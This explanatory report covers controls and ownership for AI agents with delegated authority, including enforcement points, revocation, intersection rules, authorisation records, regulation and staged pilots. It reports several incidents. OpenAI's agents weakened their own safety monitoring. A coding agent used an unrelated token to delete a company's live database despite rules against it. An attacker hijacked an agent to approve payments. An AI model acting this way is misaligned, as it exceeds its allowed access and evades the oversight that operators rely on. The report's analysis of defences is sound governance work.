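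Agents should not be able to alter these logs. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

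The last control is revocation, which means withdrawing the agent's authority. If a supervisor sees a run of strange payments, she cancels the agent's credential and the enforcement point refuses its next request. A memo suspending the agent would not stop it while its login still worked. Revocation only works if the enforcement point checks the credential on every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and an attacker exploits them to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Bucci and Lu point out that even a good system can receive a revocation while an action is under way, so the organisation should decide beforehand whether such actions may finish.

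OpenAI has built a halt mechanism of this kind for its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents it as one of several safeguards, including isolated test environments and monitoring. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by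 default.

A delay of 35 seconds would cost the retailer up to €7,000 if its agent were paying €200 every second. Revocation limits how long a fault lasts, but the retailer still needs the daily cap and the pending period.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the retailer adds a second AI agent to answer customers' messages. It can grant small refunds, which it asks the refund agent to pay. A customer who wants a larger refund of €180 might persuade the service agent to request it, and the refund agent has the authority to pay. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions uses a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. The cyber agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker then uses the agent to change contracts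 and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

The usual remedy is an intersection rule. When one agent acts for another, it may do only what both of them have permission to do. Let *S* be the service agent's permissions and *R* the refund agent's:

*S* = {read orders, message customers, refund up to €50}

*R* = {read orders, read courier records, refund up to €200}

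*S* ∩ *R* = {read orders, refund up to €50}

For amounts, the intersection is the lower limit. The refund agent therefore rejects the €180 request from the service agent, although it could pay the same sum if the customer applied directly through the returns form. A third agent in the chain could narrow the set further but never widen it. Bucci and Lu call this narrowing attenuation and warn that without it, authority may expand as it passes from system to system.

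The rule can be inconvenient. The service agent cannot read courier records, so the refund agent would have to decide the service agent's cases without checking whether the parcel arrived. The retailer could let the service agent read those records too, but that would give an agent that talks to strangers access to more customer data. It could also let the refund agent consult the records and return only a yes or no. Each exception needs to be designed and tested separately.

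The refund agent also needs a reliable way to learn the service agent's limits, since a message such as "I may refund up to €50" could be false. The retailer's identity system can provide this by issuing the service agent a signed credential, a small digital document that names the agent, the order, the €50 limit and an expiry time, such as 14:10. The identity system signs the document with a secret key. Any other system can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the document, for example by changing €50 to €500. The service agent then issues and signs a narrower credential for the refund agent, covering one refund of €50 on that order until 14:05. When the refund agent requests payment, the enforcement point checks both signatures and both expiry times, and confirms that the second credential grants nothing beyond the first.

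Copying is still a risk because an ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. NIST recommends methods that also require the holder to prove possession of a separate secret key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. A signature cannot show how often an agent has used a credential, so an agent could make five €50 payments with the same valid credential unless the payment system keeps count. Some standards for passing limits along a chain of agents are still in development, and companies that connect their agents may interpret the same limit differently.

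### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced runaway automation before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old, defective function that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

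Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but it had not connected that account to an automatic control. Its main tool for monitoring positions relied on people to notice a problem. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. With narrow exceptions, the checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a broker cannot rely on a customer's software to check that customer's orders. Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC penalised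 under the rule, paid $12 million.

The rule is close to what the retailer needs. It places an enforcement point before the action, limits totals as well as single orders, and keeps the enforcement point outside the control of the software it checks. But the case shows that a firm with a legal duty to build controls may still fail to connect them properly. Trades are also easier to check than refunds, because price and quantity describe a trade almost completely, while whether a refund is justified may depend on a blurred photograph.

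### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in a test environment. When a login failed to match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command that deleted the data in nine seconds.

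| Control | At PocketOS | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | The agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web addresses | A separate login for the agent, and no other tokens within its reach |
| Least privilege | The token could delete live data | A token that could only manage web addresses |
| Enforcement point | Railway checked that the token was valid; the ban on destructive commands was in the agent's instructions | A check outside the model on what the agent wanted to delete |
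| Rate limit | None on deletions | Nothing, since one command was enough |
| Hold | No confirmation step | Approval through a channel that the agent could not use |
| Reversible first step | Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but this older route did not | The same delay on every route |
| Log | Crane could quote the exact command afterwards | Nothing, since a log works only after the event |
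| Revocation | Nobody had time to intervene | Nothing; even a 35-second halt would have been too slow |

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about part of the cause. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that each one in effect gave access to everything. Abdelwahab replies in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Each side had reasons to blame the other, but both agree that this token could do far more than its job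 required.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the recent ones, which Railway stored in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

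Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. But the rules did exist, in Cursor's instructions and in PocketOS's own, and neither set prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the software that carries out deletions.

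### Guidance from six cyber agencies

A week after the deletion, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers each control in the refund example and recommends deciding afresh whether to authorise each request. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

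On a strict reading, even the refund agent might not qualify, since it handles payments and customers' records. On a more practical reading, the limits help determine the risk. An agent that can refund a purchase only to the original card, up to €200, is much less dangerous than one with access to the company's bank account. The guidance leaves that judgement to the organisation. It also lists dozens of practices without ranking them, which will not help a small retailer decide where to start. PocketOS suggests starting with tokens that have narrow permissions and a delay before deletions take effect.

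The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so further approvals from them may add little to the first. The World Economic Forum warns that one weakness in a shared model can spread through all of an organisation's agents at once.

### How far can built-in limits replace compliance?

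The World Economic Forum argues that governance "must be built in at the design stage". The Knight and PocketOS cases support this, since each involved a limit or rule that no machine enforced. But a system that enforces its limits perfectly can still make bad decisions within them, as Bucci and Lu acknowledge and as the napkins and gloves at Andon Labs' café show. The retailer's agent could pay €150 to a practised liar every day without triggering any check. Defenders of built-in limits can reply that the caps keep the total loss small and the log makes the pattern easier to find. That reply is good for payments but weaker for refusals. When the agent wrongly turned away 300 customers, it attempted no payment, so a control that examines only payments would have missed every case. The retailer would have to send refusals through the enforcement point as well, and hold any that contradict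 the order date.

Rules in software also contain choices that people may reasonably dispute. Suppose the retailer holds every refund for customers with more than two claims in a year. This seemingly neutral rule will also delay refunds for honest customers who have had several bad deliveries. Once an engineer has programmed the rule, it applies to everyone, and the employees who might have objected no longer see the cases. But a vague policy such as "watch for suspicious customers" leaves the same choice to each employee, where it is harder to examine. Before using an exact rule, the retailer can run it on last year's requests and count the customers whose refunds it would have held. Someone still has to decide whether that result is fair and put their name to the decision, for instance in an authorisation record, the document that states what one deployed system may do and who owns the outcome.

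Controls also take time and money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That system uses AI to read a model's reasoning, whereas comparing €64 with €200 takes almost no computing power. The retailer's main expense is people's time: reviewing the 1,500 requests above the limit, at three minutes each and €25 an hour, costs €1,875 a month. This is far less than the €720,000 that an uncapped agent could lose in an hour, although the retailer would have to guess how likely that loss is. Holding every request for review would be a mistake even if it were cheap, because people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" automatically, as NIST warns.

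The strongest objection to built-in trust is that somebody has to check the controls, and the people who built them are poorly placed to do it. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Knight's managers presumably had similar confidence in their systems. The market access rule requires brokers to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify them every year, and the cyber agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access.

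Built-in controls make those outside checks more useful. An auditor with only a policy and a sample of 200 past refunds can say whether those refunds were correct. With an enforcement point, the auditor can also try to send €201 from the agent's account, cancel the agent's credential and time how long the credential keeps working, or restore last week's database from the backup. A similar test at PocketOS would have used the web-address token to try to delete an empty volume, and would have exposed the problem before the agent did.

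## Who inside the organisation grants the authority and answers for the results?

An auditor who finds that an agent's cancelled credential still works has to tell somebody who can take the agent offline. If the retailer has not decided who that is, she may spend the afternoon going between the IT department, which runs the agent, and customer service, which uses it.

The World Economic Forum asks organisations to name an owner for five decisions about every agent they deploy: defining its role, granting and widening its authority, accepting the risk, supervising consequential actions, and approving changes. The list omits a sixth decision, withdrawing authority, although the Forum later gives an on-call "operations owner" the job of intervening when an agent crosses its limits.

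### Six decisions that need an owner

At the retailer, the head of customer service defines the agent's role as deciding refunds for faulty or returned goods. If nobody owned that role, it would grow as staff gave the agent other work. For example, a supervisor might forward a few complaints about late deliveries, and the agent might offer each customer €15. Three months later, it could be running a compensation scheme that nobody designed.

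The finance director sets the €200 limit and decides whether to raise it. If nobody holds this right, an engineer facing a long queue after a sale can raise the limit to €500 in the payment system, and it is nobody's job to object.

Accepting the risk is a separate decision, even if the same person makes it. The finance director has to state beforehand how much error the retailer will tolerate, such as the €10,200 a month that a 2% error rate would cost. If nobody has accepted a figure, every wrong refund looks like a scandal, and managers tighten or loosen the rules in response to the latest one.

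Shift supervisors oversee the consequential actions by approving refunds above €200 and checking a sample of the pending ones. If the retailer assigns this work to "the team" instead, a held refund can sit in the queue for a week because each shift thinks another is checking it.

Changes need approval because a new model, tool or instruction can alter the agent's decisions even if its limit stays the same. A second person responsible for approving the agent's instructions might have noticed that they left out the extended returns period.

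The retailer should let any supervisor stop the agent, but let only the finance director restart it or widen its authority. Suppose a supervisor sees a run of strange payments on a Saturday night and calls an engineer, who wants permission from the head of customer service before stopping the agent. If the head of customer service is on a plane, the agent keeps running. Leaving a faulty agent running could cost as much as the €25,000 daily cap, while stopping it for a day by mistake would cost about €350 in staff time, since employees would have to decide some 280 refunds themselves.

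The Forum advises organisations to settle in advance who decides when the operations owner and the person responsible for the risk disagree. At the retailer, the chief executive could decide within a day, and the agent would keep the narrower authority until then.

### The authorisation record

The retailer can put these decisions into an authorisation record. In May 2026, the Forum and the consultancy Capgemini proposed a format for such records, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An ACAP adds what one organisation has permitted one agent to do in one workflow to the technical descriptions that developers already publish of their models and agents. The retailer would need a second ACAP if it used the same agent for warranty claims.

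The ACAP has seven parts, and the retailer might fill them in like this:

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries and named owner | Decides refunds for faulty or returned goods. Owner: head of customer service |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Reads orders, photographs and courier records, including names and addresses. Customers in the EU only |
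| C. Authority and consequential events | Actions the agent may take alone, with approval or never | Alone: refunds up to €200 to the original card. With a supervisor's approval: larger refunds. Never: goodwill payments, new payees, closing accounts |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Payment system blocks unapproved refunds above €200; cap of €25,000 a day; refunds stay pending until the next day |
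| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release and for any wider authority | Results on past requests, including fraud and blurred photographs; the error rate that would justify a higher limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in use, and what changes | Weekly error rate from a sample; the 300 wrongful refusals and their cause; each new model or instruction |
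| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals and the date of the next review | Head of customer service and finance director; review every six months, and after any serious incident or new tool |

Filling in the table shows that the ban on goodwill payments has no technical enforcement point, because the payment system checks the amount and not the reason. The Forum counts part D as complete, even at the design stage, only when every limit in part C has such a point, so the retailer's part D is incomplete. The retailer could make the system require a return receipt or a recorded fault before it pays. Otherwise it should record that this limit depends on the agent following its instructions.

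The record can also stop matching the system. If an engineer raises the limit to €500 and forgets to update the document, part C will still show €200. An auditor who reads only the document won't notice the change, so for now someone has to compare the document with the system. The Forum wants the ACAP to become a format that software can read and enforce directly, which would remove this discrepancy.

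The ACAP is a proposal, and the Forum calls it an "early contribution" to standardisation. It grew out of workshops, interviews and working-group meetings. The playbook lists faster deployment and lower risk as "intended" benefits of the format, but includes no results from a company that has used it. Capgemini sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking up such methods.

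Buiting's master's thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (2026), offers a small test of a similar idea. It uses a case study at the Dutch arm of CGI, an IT consultancy, to design a versioned record of delegation decisions. The evaluation applied the design to an example on paper and collected practitioners' views, with six people answering a questionnaire. It found the structure coherent, but the arrangements a company needs to use it often only partly in place. This suggests that practitioners can make sense of such a record, though it can't show whether the record prevents bad decisions.

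### Agents that nobody has registered

A record doesn't help with an agent that managers don't know about. Employees can now build agents with little or no programming. A returns clerk at the retailer might make one that drafts her replies. Her colleagues copy it, and one of them connects it to the order system. When the clerk leaves, the agent is still in use and nobody owns it. It may not appear in the retailer's register of approved agents, because it could be running under an employee's login.

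The Forum would let such experiments begin informally. An agent would enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions. When the clerk's colleagues started to share her agent, it would have needed a record. Together, the records can serve as an inventory of agents.

Survey figures on readiness for agents can be misleading about ownership. Buiting cites a 2026 security report from Cisco in which most of the organisations surveyed planned to use agents, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from a low number. More importantly, the figure is about security, and a company could protect its agents well and still have no manager who answers for their decisions, or the reverse. Researchers could learn more about ownership by asking each company to list its agents, picking ten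 at random, and timing how long it takes to find a person who can switch each one off.

### Where should ownership sit?

Organisations can place ownership with the business unit that uses the agent, with a central AI function, or with several departments together.

The best reason to choose the business unit is that it knows the work. The head of customer service knows that the returns period is longer in December and hears about wrongful refusals within hours. The Forum also makes the adopter accountable for the agent's results in the workflow.

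The usual weakness is that a department may gain from widening an agent's authority while others bear the cost. Suppose the retailer raises the limit to €500, which gives the agent 1,000 of the 1,500 requests that people now review each month. At three minutes each, this saves 50 hours, or €1,250. If those refunds average €300 and the agent wrongly pays 20 more of them (2%) than the staff did, the retailer loses €6,000. Even five more wrong payments would cancel the saving. The saving appears in the customer service budget, while the losses may appear in a general account for refunds. The head of customer service then looks more efficient for a decision that costs the company €4,750 a month.

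A central AI team can see problems that individual departments miss. If the retailer has thirty agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model misread dates, the team can test the update once and hold it back everywhere. It can also keep the inventory of agents and stop two departments from buying the same product. McKinsey's blog post *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes a central IT role that similarly enforces standards and avoids duplication, but as a possible addition to owners who are closer to the work.

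Central ownership tends to fail because the AI team is too far from the work the agent does. The team may see a steady error rate and know nothing about a new returns policy, while customer service regards the agent as IT's problem. The team can also become a bottleneck, which tempts departments to work around it. Some of the German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed worked around compliance staff in this way.

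Under shared ownership, the business unit runs the agent, the risk department decides how much error is acceptable, and internal audit tests the arrangement later. The advantage is that the person who benefits from a wider limit cannot approve it alone. Audit must take no part in the approval, because it would later be judging its own decision.

The danger is that each department relies on the others. Suppose three reviewers would each find a serious flaw 60% of the time if they worked carefully and independently. Together they would find it 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If each assumes that the other two have done the work, and each one's chance falls to 20%, together they would find it only 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the retailer would have been better off with one careful reviewer.

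McKinsey and the Forum disagree about how far to separate these roles. McKinsey distinguishes the people who use an agent and own its output from those who build and tune it, but expects the two kinds of accountability to merge when the agent leads the work. It also lets the person who tunes an agent assess when it is ready to move from "intern" to "supervisor". The Forum requires a separate risk owner to approve any expansion. The Forum's arrangement is safer for an agent that pays out money, because it prevents tuners from judging their own work. McKinsey's is cheaper and probably adequate for an agent that sorts messages. Neither provides data comparing how the arrangements perform.

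For the refund agent, it seems best to share the work but give each decision one owner. The head of customer service answers for the results, only the finance director can raise the limit, and a central team keeps the inventory. If the retailer also charges wrong refunds to the customer service budget, the head of customer service has less reason to ask for a limit that loses money.

### When managers are personally accountable

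If a manager at the retailer approves a bad agent, she may lose a bonus. In UK financial services, she could also face action from the regulator. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) makes named individuals accountable for defined areas of a firm's business. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi explain in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that these managers must be able to show they took reasonable steps to meet that responsibility. The regime has never required them to do every task personally, so handing work to an AI agent does not in itself break the rules. The regime would cover a bank that used a similar agent to refund disputed charges, but not the retailer.

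The regime changes a manager's incentives. Suppose the agent would save the bank £100,000 a year, but a serious failure would cost it £1 million. The responsible manager would earn a £2,000 bonus for approving the agent. If managers face no personal penalty, she gains by approving it even when the chance of failure is 20% a year, which gives the bank an expected loss from failures of £200,000 a year.

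Suppose a failure would also cost her £300,000 in fines and lost earnings. At a 20% chance of failure, she refuses, as she should. But if the chance is only 1%, the bank's expected loss is £10,000, and the bank should go ahead. Her own expected loss is £3,000, still more than her bonus, so she refuses a good project. If evidence that she took reasonable steps would protect her in four cases out of five, her expected loss falls to £600 and she approves. She also has a strong reason to order tests and keep records, since they would form her defence.

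This works only if she can tell what counts as reasonable steps. If she can't, she may refuse useful agents, or collect paperwork in the hope that it will protect her. In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a post by the software vendor Aveni, quotes a remark in that report by David Geale of the FCA, who said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers.

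HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry think it too heavy a burden to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect that understanding from a senior manager. The objection has some force if understanding means explaining why a model produced a particular answer, which even its developer may be unable to do. It is weaker if the manager only has to know what the agent may do, how often it makes mistakes and how to stop it, since bank executives already answer for payment software whose code they have never read.

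The FCA appears to expect this practical kind of understanding. On 24 November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out its expectations for firms and technology companies that offer AI agents in finance. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should be able to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system.

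How much evidence a manager needs is still unclear. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*, drawn from its supervision and its work with firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The difficulty increases with the agent's autonomy. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA that drew on 140 written submissions, found that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, but many were working out how to comply as they automated more. Mills also warns that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside providers.

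The Mills Review uses the same five human roles as Feng and colleagues. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review finds the regime effective when the person is an operator, collaborator or consultant, roles in which a person still does the work with the AI or decides based on its advice. The person overseeing the bank's refund agent would be an observer, because the agent would pay refunds within set limits while the person watched the results. The review's finding therefore does not cover this kind of delegation, and the review recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies once decisions are spread across systems.

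Firms also have to work out which senior manager answers for an agent. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, have told the Treasury Committee that firms do not need a new senior manager dedicated to AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology. This could leave one manager answering for another's decision. For example, the head of retail banking might set the refund limit while the chief operations officer answers for the losses. An authorisation record that named both managers and the decision each made would at least show who accepted the risk.

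The regime may change. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements had reached the committee stage in the House of Lords.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Unlike the UK regime, the framework covers every industry, but it is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

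Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. The organisation should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people "meaningfully accountable", put technical controls in place, and enable end users to take responsibility. Most of these duties fall on the organisation that deploys the agent, which has to enable users before they have any responsibility. Under the framework, the retailer could reasonably expect a supervisor to question a €640 refund that the agent recommends only if it had first told her which records the agent can't see.

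Dividing these duties is harder when agents from two companies deal with each other. Suppose the retailer's agent claims €3,000 from a supplier for cracked kettles. It can settle claims of up to €5,000 alone, but the supplier's agent needs a person's approval above €1,000. The Forum describes this kind of mismatch between a buyer's and a vendor's agents but offers no general rule for resolving it. The two companies could agree in their contract that the agents can make binding settlements alone only within both agents' limits, and that a named person at each company must approve anything larger.

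## How does an organisation move from AI advice to delegated decisions?

The finance director, who can widen the refund agent's authority, must still decide when to do so. Organisations commonly start with an agent that affects nothing and let it do more as evidence of its reliability builds up. The World Economic Forum advises choosing early uses where errors do little damage and can be reversed, and where the organisation already has examples of good decisions to compare with the agent's. Before each increase in authority, the agent must pass a test called a promotion gate.

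### From silent running to sampled review

The retailer could take its agent through five stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides every request, but nobody sees or uses its answers | How often it differs from staff, and who was right | A serious error that nobody can explain: stop and repair |
| Advice | Shows an employee a draft decision | What staff correct, and how much time they save | Staff correct more drafts, or copy bad ones |
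| Approval | Prepares the payment and waits for an employee | Rejected payments, and whether the controls work on real orders | Too many rejections, or an attempt to act outside the mandate |
| Later review | Pays; an employee checks every decision afterwards | Complaints, repeat claims and other real outcomes | Any severe error, or an error rate above the agreed limit |
| Sampled review | Pays; an employee checks a sample | Whether the error rate changes over time | Too many errors in a sample, or a new model, tool or policy |

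Silent running gives the cleanest comparison, because employees decide without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose the employees and the agent differ on 600 of a month's 10,000 requests. A supervisor can judge those 600 in 30 hours, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. She should also check some requests where they agreed, since an employee and an agent can both overlook the extended returns period. But silent running can't show how customers would respond to the agent. For example, if the agent would have asked for a second photograph, nobody finds out what it would have shown.

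Once employees see the agent's drafts, their decisions are no longer an independent check. If they accept 98% of the drafts, the drafts may be very good, or the employees may be copying them. The retailer can find out which by withholding the draft on one request in twenty, chosen at random, and comparing the employee's decision with the withheld draft.

The approval stage tests the agent on steps that drafting doesn't involve, such as picking the right order in the payment system. Supervisors should record why they reject a payment, because refunding the wrong customer once is a more serious error than entering the wrong reason code ten times.

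When staff review decisions only after the agent has acted, its mistakes can reach customers. The overnight delay on payments lets staff cancel a wrong refund, but a customer who was wrongly refused one has already been told. This stage saves little work because employees still check everything, and its main value is the evidence it produces.

The retailer saves time at the sampled review stage, but problems can also go unnoticed for longest there. Suppose an employee checks 50 of the agent's decisions each week, and three or more errors send the agent back to an earlier stage. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 10%, the first week's sample has an 89% chance of triggering the step back. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is 19% a week, so the retailer would take more than five weeks on average to react. By then the agent would have made about 300 wrong decisions. The retailer would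 react faster with a larger sample or a rule that counts errors over several weeks.

The retailer should set these triggers before the agent starts, while nobody has savings to defend. The right step back depends on the problem. After a change of model, the new version should run silently while the old one or the staff decide, so that the retailer can make a fresh comparison. After a wave of fraudulent claims, the agent should go back to waiting for approval, because the retailer needs to stop bad payments immediately.

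### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used similar stages for medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it approved an AI system from Nolla Health that issues first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews each one afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

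The system's authority is narrow at every stage. It serves adults in Utah and uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved treatments. It can't invent a treatment, prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That article describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which would extend it to the 600th, with daily reviews. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

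Nolla Health says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the rate were exactly 96%, physicians would dispute about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disputes would be under 2% (0.96¹⁰⁰). If the pilot could continue only after 100 prescriptions without a dispute, it would almost certainly stop there. But two competent physicians may prefer different creams for the same skin, so somebody has to decide which disputes count as errors, ideally before seeing the results.

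The state's permission is also limited. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for twelve months, only for the service the company proposed, and states that this is not an endorsement. Utah can relax only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all.

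Utah had already started a pilot with another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions. The AI confirms the patient's identity, checks a photograph of the label or pill bottle against a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the dose or start a new drug. The stages below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

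| | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | First prescription from a short list of skin treatments | Renewal of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed |
| Physician approves each one beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Until the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | Weekly | Monthly, 5–10% of renewals |

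The renewal pilot has the longer trial even though a clinician has already chosen the drug. This makes sense if Utah is judging how severe the errors could be as well as how hard the decision is. The pilot's list of about 190 drugs includes anticoagulants, heart medicines and antidepressants, and a wrong renewal of an anticoagulant could do far more harm than an unsuitable acne cream.

In the renewal pilot's first five months, the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI depended on how agreement was counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Because the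 second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to refer a case to a physician for clinical reasons instead of renewing, and called the other 31% overly cautious. A needless referral mostly wastes time, while a wrong renewal can injure someone, so a combined agreement rate would hide the difference. The retailer should likewise count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

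The agreement lists what the company will measure in each phase, including physicians' agreement rate and how often pharmacists ask for a human review, but sets no pass mark for any of these. The state can end the pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify a result that would restore prior approval once the AI has moved to later review. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase differently, as a check on 10% of cases rather than all of them.

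In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and said it had learned of the project only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The two sides later set up a joint working group, and Nolla Health consulted the board before starting the acne pilot.

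Public Citizen, a US consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is strongest for rare errors. If an AI makes 1,000 renewals in a month and two of them are dangerous, a random 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 19% chance. Patients and pharmacists may notice some of the errors the sample misses. But if physicians reviewed every renewal indefinitely, the pilot would free little of the physician time it is supposed to free.

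*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy after about three months, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways a determined attacker might misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician was still authorising every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents is much stronger evidence that the AI and the physicians were safe together than that the AI would be safe alone.

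### What a clean record proves

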